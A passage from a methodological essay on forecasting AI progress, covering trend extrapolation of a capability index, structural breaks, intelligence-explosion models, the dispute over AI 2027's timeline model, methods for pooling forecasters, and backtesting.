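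Davidson's estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are measured by growth in researchers' total working years, and 15% if they are measured by growth in the computing power of the largest AI systems. Davidson combines the three and assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible. His central estimate is 8%, and plausible inputs give results from 1% to 18%.

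This range is the main difference from climatology. Two people using Davidson's method may compute different baselines, while meteorologists with the same weather records will compute nearly the same one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2036 and it arrives by then. Her log score will be better than the baseline's by 3.7 if the baseline was 1%, but by only 0.8 if it was 18%.

The method also ignores how close current systems are to the goal. Epoch AI lists this as a weakness and says it made the near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2022 were far from AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is now near would say the method makes them too low. This is tolerable in a baseline, which is meant to show how much the forecaster's knowledge of actual AI systems adds. The forecaster should settle the inputs before seeing any outcomes.

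### A limit for the pace of progress

The ECI rises over time, but the distribution of its half-year gains may stay the same. If it does, the past gains can serve as a climatology (a historical base rate) for future gains, and their mean is the baseline forecast. Forecasting that mean for every period extends the old trend.

On a random walk with drift, the gains are independent of one another, so a forecaster who knows this half-year's gain can't forecast the next one any better than the mean does. The content horizon is zero. If part of each shock carries over into the next period, as Farmer and Lafond inferred for industrial technologies, the latest gains help a little. With their value of $\theta = 0.63$, the best forecast of the next period's gain has a content of

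$$\frac{\theta^2}{1+\theta^2} = 28\%,$$

and content is zero from the second period on. The same model that beats no change for decades can therefore say nothing about whether the year after next will be faster or slower than average.

The average pace over several years is easier to forecast than the pace in any one of them. The 80% range for the ECI's average gain is 11.8 ± 9 points a year over the next year and 11.8 ± 5.6 over the next five. Good and bad half-years partly cancel, much as averaging over eight days removes small weather systems. Averaging does not remove the error in the estimated drift.

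All of this assumes that the mean gain stays the same, which is hard to reconcile with the faster pace Epoch AI found after April 2024. Seven changes are too few to determine whether the mean has changed.

### Surer of the direction, less sure of the level

In a weather forecast, the signal fades as the error grows. In a trend forecast both grow, and the signal grows faster. The expected gain in the ECI is proportional to time, whereas the standard error grows at first with roughly the square root of time. The ratio of the two is

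$$\frac{\mu t}{K\sqrt{t + t^2/m}},$$

which rises towards a ceiling of $\mu\sqrt{m}/K$, just under 4 for the ECI.

| | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain divided by its standard error | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 80% range for the score | 179 ± 9 | 226 ± 28 |
| Chance of a gain of at least 10 points | 61% | 98% |
| Chance of landing within 5 points of the centre | 54% | 19% |

A five-year forecast can therefore be more or less useful than a one-year forecast, depending on its purpose. A benchmark developer who wants to know whether today's hardest tests will be too easy should trust the five-year forecast more. An official who must set the score that triggers a regulation, and wants it triggered in a particular year, should trust the five-year forecast less.

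The ceiling depends only on the drift, the noise and the length of the record, so the model's confidence about direction never declines. That is suspicious for a forecast thirty years ahead, because the formula leaves out the chance that the trend will change.

### How long the trend will last

Suppose structural breaks in a trend arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. The probability of no break in $t$ years is $e^{-0.2t}$, which is 82% after one year, 50% after about 3.5 years, 37% after five and 14% after ten.

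A break doesn't make the old forecast worthless at once, because a new drift takes time to move the level. Let each break change the drift by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. A break at time $u$ that changes the drift by $\delta$ will have changed the level by $\delta(t-u)$ at time $t$. Adding up the variance over all the times at which a break could occur, at a rate of $\lambda_b$ per period, gives

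$$\lambda_b s^2\int_0^t (t-u)^2\,du = \frac{\lambda_b s^2 t^3}{3}.$$

Noise grows with $t$ and drift error with $t^2$, but breaks grow with $t^3$. They hardly matter at first and eventually outweigh everything else. For an illustration, let $s$ be 3.5 points per half-year, the size of the change that Epoch found in 2024, and keep the rate of 0.2 breaks a year:

| Years ahead | 80% range, no breaks | 80% range, with breaks | Gain ÷ standard error, no breaks | Gain ÷ standard error, with breaks |
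|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 9 | ± 9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | ± 19 | ± 23 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | ± 28 | ± 40 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | ± 50 | ± 96 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

When a trend can break, confidence about the direction of change peaks about three years ahead and then falls. Skill relative to a forecast of no change also eventually declines towards zero. Forecasts of such a trend therefore have something like a limit, though a gradual one.

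The three and a half years of ECI data contain one apparent break, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.6 breaks a year, at 95% confidence. The table also counts some uncertainty twice, because the 2024 change already inflates the estimate of $K$. A forecaster who uses such a rate is making a judgment, and she should give her reasons for expecting a break in either direction.

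The usual reason to expect a slowdown is that developers can increase compute only as fast as they can get money, chips and electricity. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes a model, built by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which diminishing returns begin in 2029, when they expect growth in compute to slow. A government or a developer could also slow progress deliberately, which is why Lifland and colleagues attach a condition to their forecasts.

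New training methods could change the trend. *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's view from early 2025 that training models to act as agents might raise the growth rate permanently, or might give a one-time boost that would soon run out. The ECI rose 7.9 and 9.1 points in the two half-years to September 2026, compared with an average of 5.9 per half-year over the whole record. These gains are evidence against a boost that ended quickly, but they don't rule out one that ends in 2027.

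The other reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems increasingly help with AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI report that by mid-August 2026 the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But this figure measures activity, including time spent on bad ideas. OpenAI itself noted that more compute and human steering make the figure harder to interpret.

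Diminishing returns work against faster growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of gains that researchers could make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Compute may also limit what extra AI researchers can achieve, because they need it for their experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), this depends mainly on how easily extra research labour can substitute for experiments. If it substitutes poorly, software progress alone can cause an explosion only under a condition so strong that a fixed staff of human researchers could also have caused one. If it substitutes well, an explosion looks at least possible. There is thus good evidence that AI is used in research, but only weak evidence of how much that use speeds up progress.

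### Small changes that move the date a long way

Unlike the weather, AI progress that follows a steady trend isn't chaotic, but that doesn't necessarily make it predictable much further ahead. If the starting ECI is two points too high and the drift is known, the forecast will still be two points too high in ten years. In a chaotic system, the same error would have doubled many times. But models in which AI speeds up its own development are very sensitive in another way.

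In such models the growth rate rises with capability. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, and suppose

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, dividing both sides by $A^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating from the starting level $A_0$ gives

$$A^{-\varepsilon} = A_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon ct.$$

The left side reaches zero, and $A$ reaches infinity, at the finite time

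$$T^* = \frac{1}{\varepsilon c A_0^{\varepsilon}} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g},$$

where $g = cA_0^{\varepsilon}$ is today's growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The date marks a point before which the model must have stopped describing reality, possibly after a very large increase.

An error in the starting level does little to this date. With $c$ fixed and $\varepsilon = 0.39$, raising $A_0$ by 1% brings a date 17 months away forward by about two days. The exponent matters far more because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Li and colleagues write it as $\lambda - \beta$, where $\lambda$ measures how much extra research labour helps and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. For illustration, they take 1.40 and 1.01 from earlier work by Chan and colleagues, with growth that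 starts at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $\varepsilon$ | Months until $A$ is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 1.01 | 0.53 | 12 |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 26 |
| 1.26 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | −0.01 | never |

Changing each number by 10% can more than double the wait. The last row is plausible because, as Ord describes the underlying economic theory, $\lambda$ is at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The central estimate also moves from 16.65 to 19 months if "doubling every 4.5 months" means the actual time the first doubling takes, rather than today's rate extended.

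Uncertainty about $\varepsilon$ also gives the wait a very long tail. The wait exceeds $t$ exactly when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(gt)$, so if the forecaster gives some probability to values of $\varepsilon$ just above zero, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.78, the median wait is still 17 months, but the wait has a 14% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The mean wait is infinite, so a forecaster using this model should report percentiles instead of an average date.

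Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random, and faster as capability rises. In their model, uncertainty about the date of the explosion shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so waiting helps less than one would hope. The standard deviation is about 14% of the expected wait if each improvement raises capability by 10%, and 37% if each one doubles it.

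Acceleration is also hard to detect early. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees each one arrive, would need to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. With improvements of 10% and an error rate of 5%, their formula gives about 29, which would take roughly 11 of the 17 months. Real observers would need longer, since they see only manuscripts and product releases. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, the maintainers withdrew three within a day because of a sign error.

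Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time also depends on the exact form of the equation. Ord points out that if $A^{1+\varepsilon}$ becomes $A\log A$, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Capability then takes equally long to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million. He also shows that reaching infinity in finite time requires the duration of each round of improvement to shrink toward zero. If training and testing a new system always take at least some fixed time, the asymptote disappears. Li and colleagues reach the same result for a fixed delay in deployment.

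This kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot modelled one to two thousand years of world population with a curve that fitted the past well but implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. An accompanying timeline model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading developer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

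The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's task horizon at 80% success. It started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. In one version, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

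This is the accelerating curve above with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The 10% was a fixed input, even though lowering it to 8% would have added 11 months to the wait. The model then shortened the wait further to allow for AI's help with research.

The starting task horizon doesn't appear in the sum. As titotal noted, a horizon that starts at a nanosecond becomes infinite on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes. The threshold for a superhuman coder hardly matters either. One forecaster set it at 1.5 months and another at ten years, but without the allowance for AI's help, the accelerating curve takes only eight months to go from the lower threshold to the higher one. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take more than two years.

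METR's data couldn't justify this particular curve. With only 11 data points, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and they matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite task horizon by 2030, while the other was at a few months. The critique ends with six curves, none of which titotal endorses, and the dates on which they reach the two thresholds:

| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
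|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its model had contained errors. One error was in how the model interpolated the speed-up from AI's help, which rises from 1.1 times today to 8.5 times at the superhuman coder. The code set the halfway value at 3.06, but the forecasters had meant 1.87. Correcting this alone delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved one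 forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

titotal's test changed the starting task horizon but kept the first doubling at 4.5 months. The forecasters replied that doubling time should depend on capability, so a less capable AI should also start with slower doublings. By that rule, a start at 15 nanoseconds implies a first doubling of about 16 years and an infinite task horizon only after 163 years. This reply removes the absurd result, but the date is still just as sensitive to the 10%.

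The forecasters also said they should have given acceleration more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon, because METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute and research, the task horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument is sound if one accepts that definition and that such an AI is possible, although Titotal had dismissed infinite task horizons as unreasonable. The argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins. In their reply, the forecasters conceded that the curve is probably too steep at short task horizons, judging by the main author's intuition.

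The same forecasters expect the ECI to rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with software efficiency. They think it would accelerate only if AI made research faster. A forecast for a task-horizon milestone therefore carries a risk of sudden acceleration that a forecast of the same date for an ECI milestone may not.

The commentary *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views of how closely a model must match past data, and argues that titotal demanded too close a match in places. But a model that forecasts a date needs some support for the input that determines it, and here the data provided almost none. The forecasters' best defence is that people must plan for AI anyway and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That justifies publishing the model with a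 range wide enough to cover the other curves.

Their later revisions suggest how wide that would have to be. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months in early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### What carries over from weather forecasting

Proper scores, named baselines and corrections for bias all work for a trend, because none of them requires the level to have a stable average. The check that an ensemble's spread matches its error also works, but AI forecasters have too few outcomes to run it on one series. They can pool several series if they first divide each error by that series' usual noise, as Farmer and Lafond did.

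AI forecasters can also use ensembles, but they should vary the drift, the chance and size of breaks, and the shape of the curve rather than the starting state. Weather services vary the starting state because small errors there grow fastest. Varying only the starting state in an AI forecast would give far too narrow a range, since a starting error of two points is trivial beside a five-year range of ± 28.

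Progress that follows a trend has no single forecast skill horizon. For the ECI, knowing the latest gains is almost no help in predicting the pace beyond the next period, while confidence about the direction can keep rising for about three years. Forecasts of the level have no natural cutoff, so the limit depends on how much uncertainty the reader can tolerate. If the trend holds, a reader who can tolerate an 80% range of ±15 points can use the simple trend forecast for a little over two years, and one who can tolerate ±28 points can use it for five.

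## Combining several models and forecasters, and what their disagreement shows

A forecaster who varies the drift, the risk of breaks and the shape of the curve gets several distributions for one milestone, and she can usually find other people's forecasts too. She then has to combine them, and her choice of method can change the result more than any one forecast does.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

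She first makes sure that all the forecasts are about the same milestone under the same conditions. Then she collects full distributions, including each person's probability that the milestone never arrives, because a median alone doesn't show how sure someone is. Finally, she averages the probabilities at each date. If $F_i(t)$ is forecaster $i$'s probability of arrival by date $t$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the combined forecast is

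$$F(t) = \sum_i w_i F_i(t).$$

A linear pool is a weighted average of several forecasts' probabilities. Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody has a long track record. Grace and colleagues averaged their survey respondents' curves this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pooled three ways of forecasting when AI will automate coding, and each author chose his own weights.

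There are two common alternatives. One averages the dates at each percentile, so the combined median is the average of the medians. The other averages the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, at each date and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose Carl expects a milestone in 2030 and Dora expects it in 2046, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three years:

| Arrival by | Carl | Dora | Linear pool | Average of dates | Average of log odds |
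|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | under 0.01% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 2034 | 91% | under 0.01% | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| 2038 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2042 | over 99.99% | 9% | 55% | 91% | 98% |
| 2046 | over 99.99% | 50% | 75% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

All three methods give a median of 2038, but the 80% range runs from 2027 to 2048 for the linear pool, from 2034 to 2042 for averaged dates, and from 2036 to 2040 for averaged log odds. Averaging dates gives an 80% chance of arrival between 2034 and 2042, though Carl and Dora each put that chance at only about 8%. Averaging log odds also gives great influence to anyone who claims near-certainty. For example, Dora's tiny probability of arrival by 2034 almost cancels Carl's 91%. When forecasters disagree this much about a date, the linear pool is the safest of the three methods.

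Its weakness is that it tends to be underconfident. In the earlier 100-milestone example, Ann and Ben were both calibrated. Pooling Ben's 90% and 15% with Ann's constant 30% gives 60% and 22.5%, although 90% and 15% of those milestones arrived. With a record like this, a forecaster can recalibrate the pool by fitting

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the pooled probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Here $a = 1.23$ and $b = 2.39$ restore the right frequencies. Nobody has 100 resolved forecasts of AI milestones ten years ahead, so a long-range pool has to go out uncorrected. A correction learned from 18 months of unusually fast progress would mostly move every date earlier.

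### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

The variance of a linear pool splits into two parts. If forecaster $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average of the means,

$$\text{pooled variance} = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{within forecasters}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between forecasters}}.$$

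For Carl and Dora, the variance within forecasters is 3² = 9. Each mean is eight years from 2038, so the variance between forecasters is 8² = 64. The total variance is 73, of which disagreement accounts for 88%, and the pooled standard deviation is about 8.5 years.

A forecaster should publish this split because it shows what kind of new information would help. If better data cut Carl's and Dora's standard deviations from three years to two, the pooled standard deviation would fall only from 8.5 years to 8.2. Finding out why their forecasts differ by 16 years could reduce it much more. The pooled forecast also has two peaks, with only a 5% chance of arrival between 2035 and 2041, so a summary such as "2038, give or take 8.5 years" would be centered on the least likely part of its range.

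When a panel publishes only median answers, readers can't see how much its members disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute gives quartiles of 2039 and 2065 for its experts' AGI forecast. If these are the medians of the quartiles that individual experts gave, they describe a typical expert's uncertainty, and a linear pool of the same experts' forecasts would have a wider range because it would also reflect their disagreement.

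Disagreement has one benefit. For any yes-or-no outcome $o$, an equally weighted pool with probability $\bar p$ satisfies

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \text{average of } (p_i - o)^2 - \text{variance of the } p_i.$$

The pool's Brier score is better than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, so pooling gains nothing when everyone gives the same probability. Ann and Ben's scores average 0.165 and their pool scores 0.14, though Ben alone does better, at 0.12.

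### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared error, with standard deviation $S$, and an error of her own, with standard deviation $U$. For $n$ forecasters,

$$\text{expected variance among forecasts} = U^2, \qquad \text{expected squared error of their average} = S^2 + \frac{U^2}{n}.$$

The shared error moves everyone's forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't show up in the spread. If $S$ is four years and $U$ is one, ten forecasters will differ from one another by about a year, but their average will typically be wrong by four years, and adding more forecasters of the same kind would not help.

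In AI forecasting, METR's measurements are a likely source of shared error, since they supplied nearly three-quarters of the quantitative results in Costa's audit. METR's method treats every doubling of the time a task takes people as the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Their curve also predicted held-out results better under several proper scoring rules.

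Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Everyone who extrapolates METR's doublings treats the two steps as equal and relies on METR's task lengths. For 29% of the tasks, those lengths are an expert's estimate because METR lacked valid timings. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that task horizons have grown exponentially.

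Different methods can share errors too. The three methods in the August update extrapolate METR's task horizon, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. But each method only sets how capable an automated coder must be. One shared model then calculates when AI will reach that level, so an error in its assumed growth of computing power would shift all three dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that its authors may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose them without first looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

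The date from that simple model depends heavily on its inputs. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. With the doubling time of about 3.5 months that the authors derive from Anthropic's staff surveys, this growth takes 15 months. If uplift is only 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 takes 44 months at the 5-month doubling time. Since one method can give anything from 15 to 44 months, close agreement among three medians is weak support for the date.

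Forecasters also react to the same news. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm, but notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data. Lifland and colleagues then used six approaches to forecast when an AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers, and the central dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the approaches used METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so an error in that evidence could affect most of the forecasts at once.

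People who follow each other's work may change their minds together for good reasons. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. How much weight such agreement deserves depends on whether the forecasters used independent evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50% and new evidence moves each of them to 80%. If their evidence was independent, each piece multiplies the odds by four, and together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If they read the same report, the combined forecast should still be 80%. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies, so forecasters should name their main sources.

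The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project gathers climate simulations from research centres that choose to take part, and many of their models share code. The collection is not a random sample of all the models consistent with physics, so the share of models that predict a result isn't the probability of that result. For its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore combined the models with observed warming and separate evidence on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Published AI forecasts aren't a random sample either, because they come from people interested enough in the subject to publish. Their average can change because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

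Weather services check the spread of their forecasts against many past errors, but nobody can do this for AI milestones because each one arrives only once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest task horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The three groups may have agreed too closely, but it would take many such cases to show that their spread is usually too small, and by how much.

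### The dispute over whether progress is levelling off

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that growth continues or speeds up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a curve that levels off fits METR's data about as well. METR had tried an S-shaped curve and concluded that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

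An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the version of METR's test that they used, o3 (April 2025) had a task horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes. A curve with its inflection point between them, in June, levels off at roughly three to five hours.

Their second model separates the abilities of the base model from those gained through reasoning:

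$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the task horizon, $b$ and $r$ are S-curves for base and reasoning ability, and the $r$ term applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a simplified version, a product of staggered S-curves, grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. In their account, reasoning began to drive growth just as base models were slowing down, and growth will continue only if another breakthrough as large as reasoning follows. They leave open whether to expect one.

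The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't fair. They measured every error on the same data they had used to fit the curves, and their curves have more parameters than METR's, which makes a close fit easier. They also fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the task horizon itself, the measure used in the comparison, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on a 150-minute task horizon adds 225 to the squared error, while predicting 8 minutes instead of 4 adds 16. The S-curve can therefore fit the early models badly with little effect on its total error. Fitting all the curves to models released before 2025 and scoring their forecasts for 2025 would have been more informative, though it would have left very few data points.

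Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their warning is still sound, but the single S-curve they fitted has not held up. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, had a task horizon of 289 minutes on the same version of the test, already near or above the curve's ceiling. On the newer version, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of four to seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although the interval around it starts at five.

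The two-part model is harder to dismiss because it differs from the exponential only after mid-2026, when METR was struggling to measure the best models with its tests. METR's report on Anthropic counts against a plateau, as do the large recent gains in the ECI. However, Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a general acceleration also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

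Naam cites evidence from real work that the task horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is a good reason to doubt the extrapolations for everyday work, but it does not show a plateau, because the horizon was still growing.

A forecaster can include such a model in a linear pool without relying on it entirely. If she gives the levelling curve a weight of 20%, and its ceiling is below her milestone, the pooled probability cannot exceed 80%. She should change the weight as results come in. If new results are ten times as likely under continued growth as under levelling, the weight falls from 20% to about 2%.

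### How far apart current forecasts are

The best-known recent forecasts differ in what they forecast and in what they assume:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | it arrives before 2100 | median 2047 |
| The same experts | eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | none | median 2030 |
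| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | automated coder | unclear at the time | median mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | automated coder | progress as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | no substantial deliberate slowdown | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

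The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is more demanding than the one for an automated coder, which only has to be good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

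The experts' date for AGI is 2050, about 22 years after Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an automated coder. The experts' date for eight-hour software tasks is 2030, 20 years before their date for AGI. An automated coder is probably harder to build than a model that does eight-hour tasks, so the experts would probably expect it after 2030. The difference in milestones therefore explains at most about 20 of the 22 years.

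The answer is very different if we start from the other milestone. AI that automates all white-collar work is close to the institute's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. That is still more than 20 years earlier than the experts' forecast. The two forecasts were made half a year apart, before and after METR's November report, but that difference in timing can explain little of such a large gap.

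The groups disagree about what happens after AI automates software work, which is why the milestone matters so much more to one of them. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research, so their milestones follow one another closely. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would replace human researchers before 2029, about half a year after his April forecast for an automated coder. The experts' medians put two decades between long software tasks and expert work in every office job. Better measurements of today's coding models will not settle that disagreement.

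Both forecasts depend on conditions that make the dates look earlier. Without their condition, the experts' date moves from 2050 to about 2057. Halstead's 60% assumes that only technical limits slow progress. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that kept an automated coder from arriving by January 2030, his unconditional probability would be 45%.

Who is surveyed also matters. The newest AI Impacts survey, the source of the 2042 date for "every task", covers researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio reports a 10% response rate and says the survey's authors warn that their sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues.

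Even people with the same model and data can disagree. A co-author at the AI Futures Project says that, apart from the model's parameters, his biggest difference with Kokotajlo over when automated coders will arrive comes from "vibes". Kokotajlo's intuition is that coding agents will reach that level in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while the co-author's is that they will take longer. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers METR's findings consistent with what the companies had already said, but puts the chance of an AI that replaces human researchers in 2027 below 50%.

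## How accurate AI forecasts have been at different horizons

Researchers and forecasters have made public predictions about AI for a decade, and many can now be scored because their dates have passed. Most of these were made about a year ahead, and a few were made two or three years ahead. For horizons beyond five years, the main record is a single survey from 2016.

### How a backtest works

A forecaster without a track record can test her method on the past, as Farmer and Lafond did with their hindcasts. She picks an earlier date, called the origin, and forecasts six months, one year and two years ahead using only what people knew then. She then moves the origin forward, adds the data available by the new date, and forecasts again. Statisticians call this an expanding window because the method has more data each time. Finally, she groups the errors by horizon and compares each group with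 a baseline.

The eight half-yearly ECI scores are enough for a small example. It uses the random walk with drift and starts in March 2024, the first date with two past changes to average:

| Forecast horizon | Number of forecasts | Average error, trend | Average error, no change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 0.48 |
| 1 year | 4 | 8.5 | 15.4 | 0.45 |
| 18 months | 3 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 0.40 |
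| 2 years | 2 | 22.4 | 30.7 | 0.27 |

Skill does not fall between six months and two years when forecasts from the same starting dates are compared. Only forecasts from March and September 2024 have a two-year outcome, and their skill is 0.23, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.27 from the shortest horizon to the longest. Skill appears to fall by almost half when the shorter horizons also include forecasts from other dates, because the slow period under GPT-4 made up most of the data available in March and September 2024.

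The 14 forecasts also overlap. The two that reach two years ahead share 18 of their 24 months, and all 14 were too low because each one's average includes the same slow period. Forecasters should therefore report how many separate periods a backtest covers, as well as how many forecasts it contains.

It is hard to limit a backtest to information that was available at the time of the forecast. The ECI did not exist in March 2024, and its scores for early models come from calculations that included later models. A strict backtest would use only the benchmark results that were public at the time. The forecaster also has to choose her method without using the outcomes. If she tries ten methods and reports the one with the smallest errors, she should expect larger errors on new data.

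### Why long questions can look easy

Forecasting websites have far more data than any one index. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a less formal site for hobbyists. All the forecasts were for resolved yes-or-no questions, which could be on any subject.

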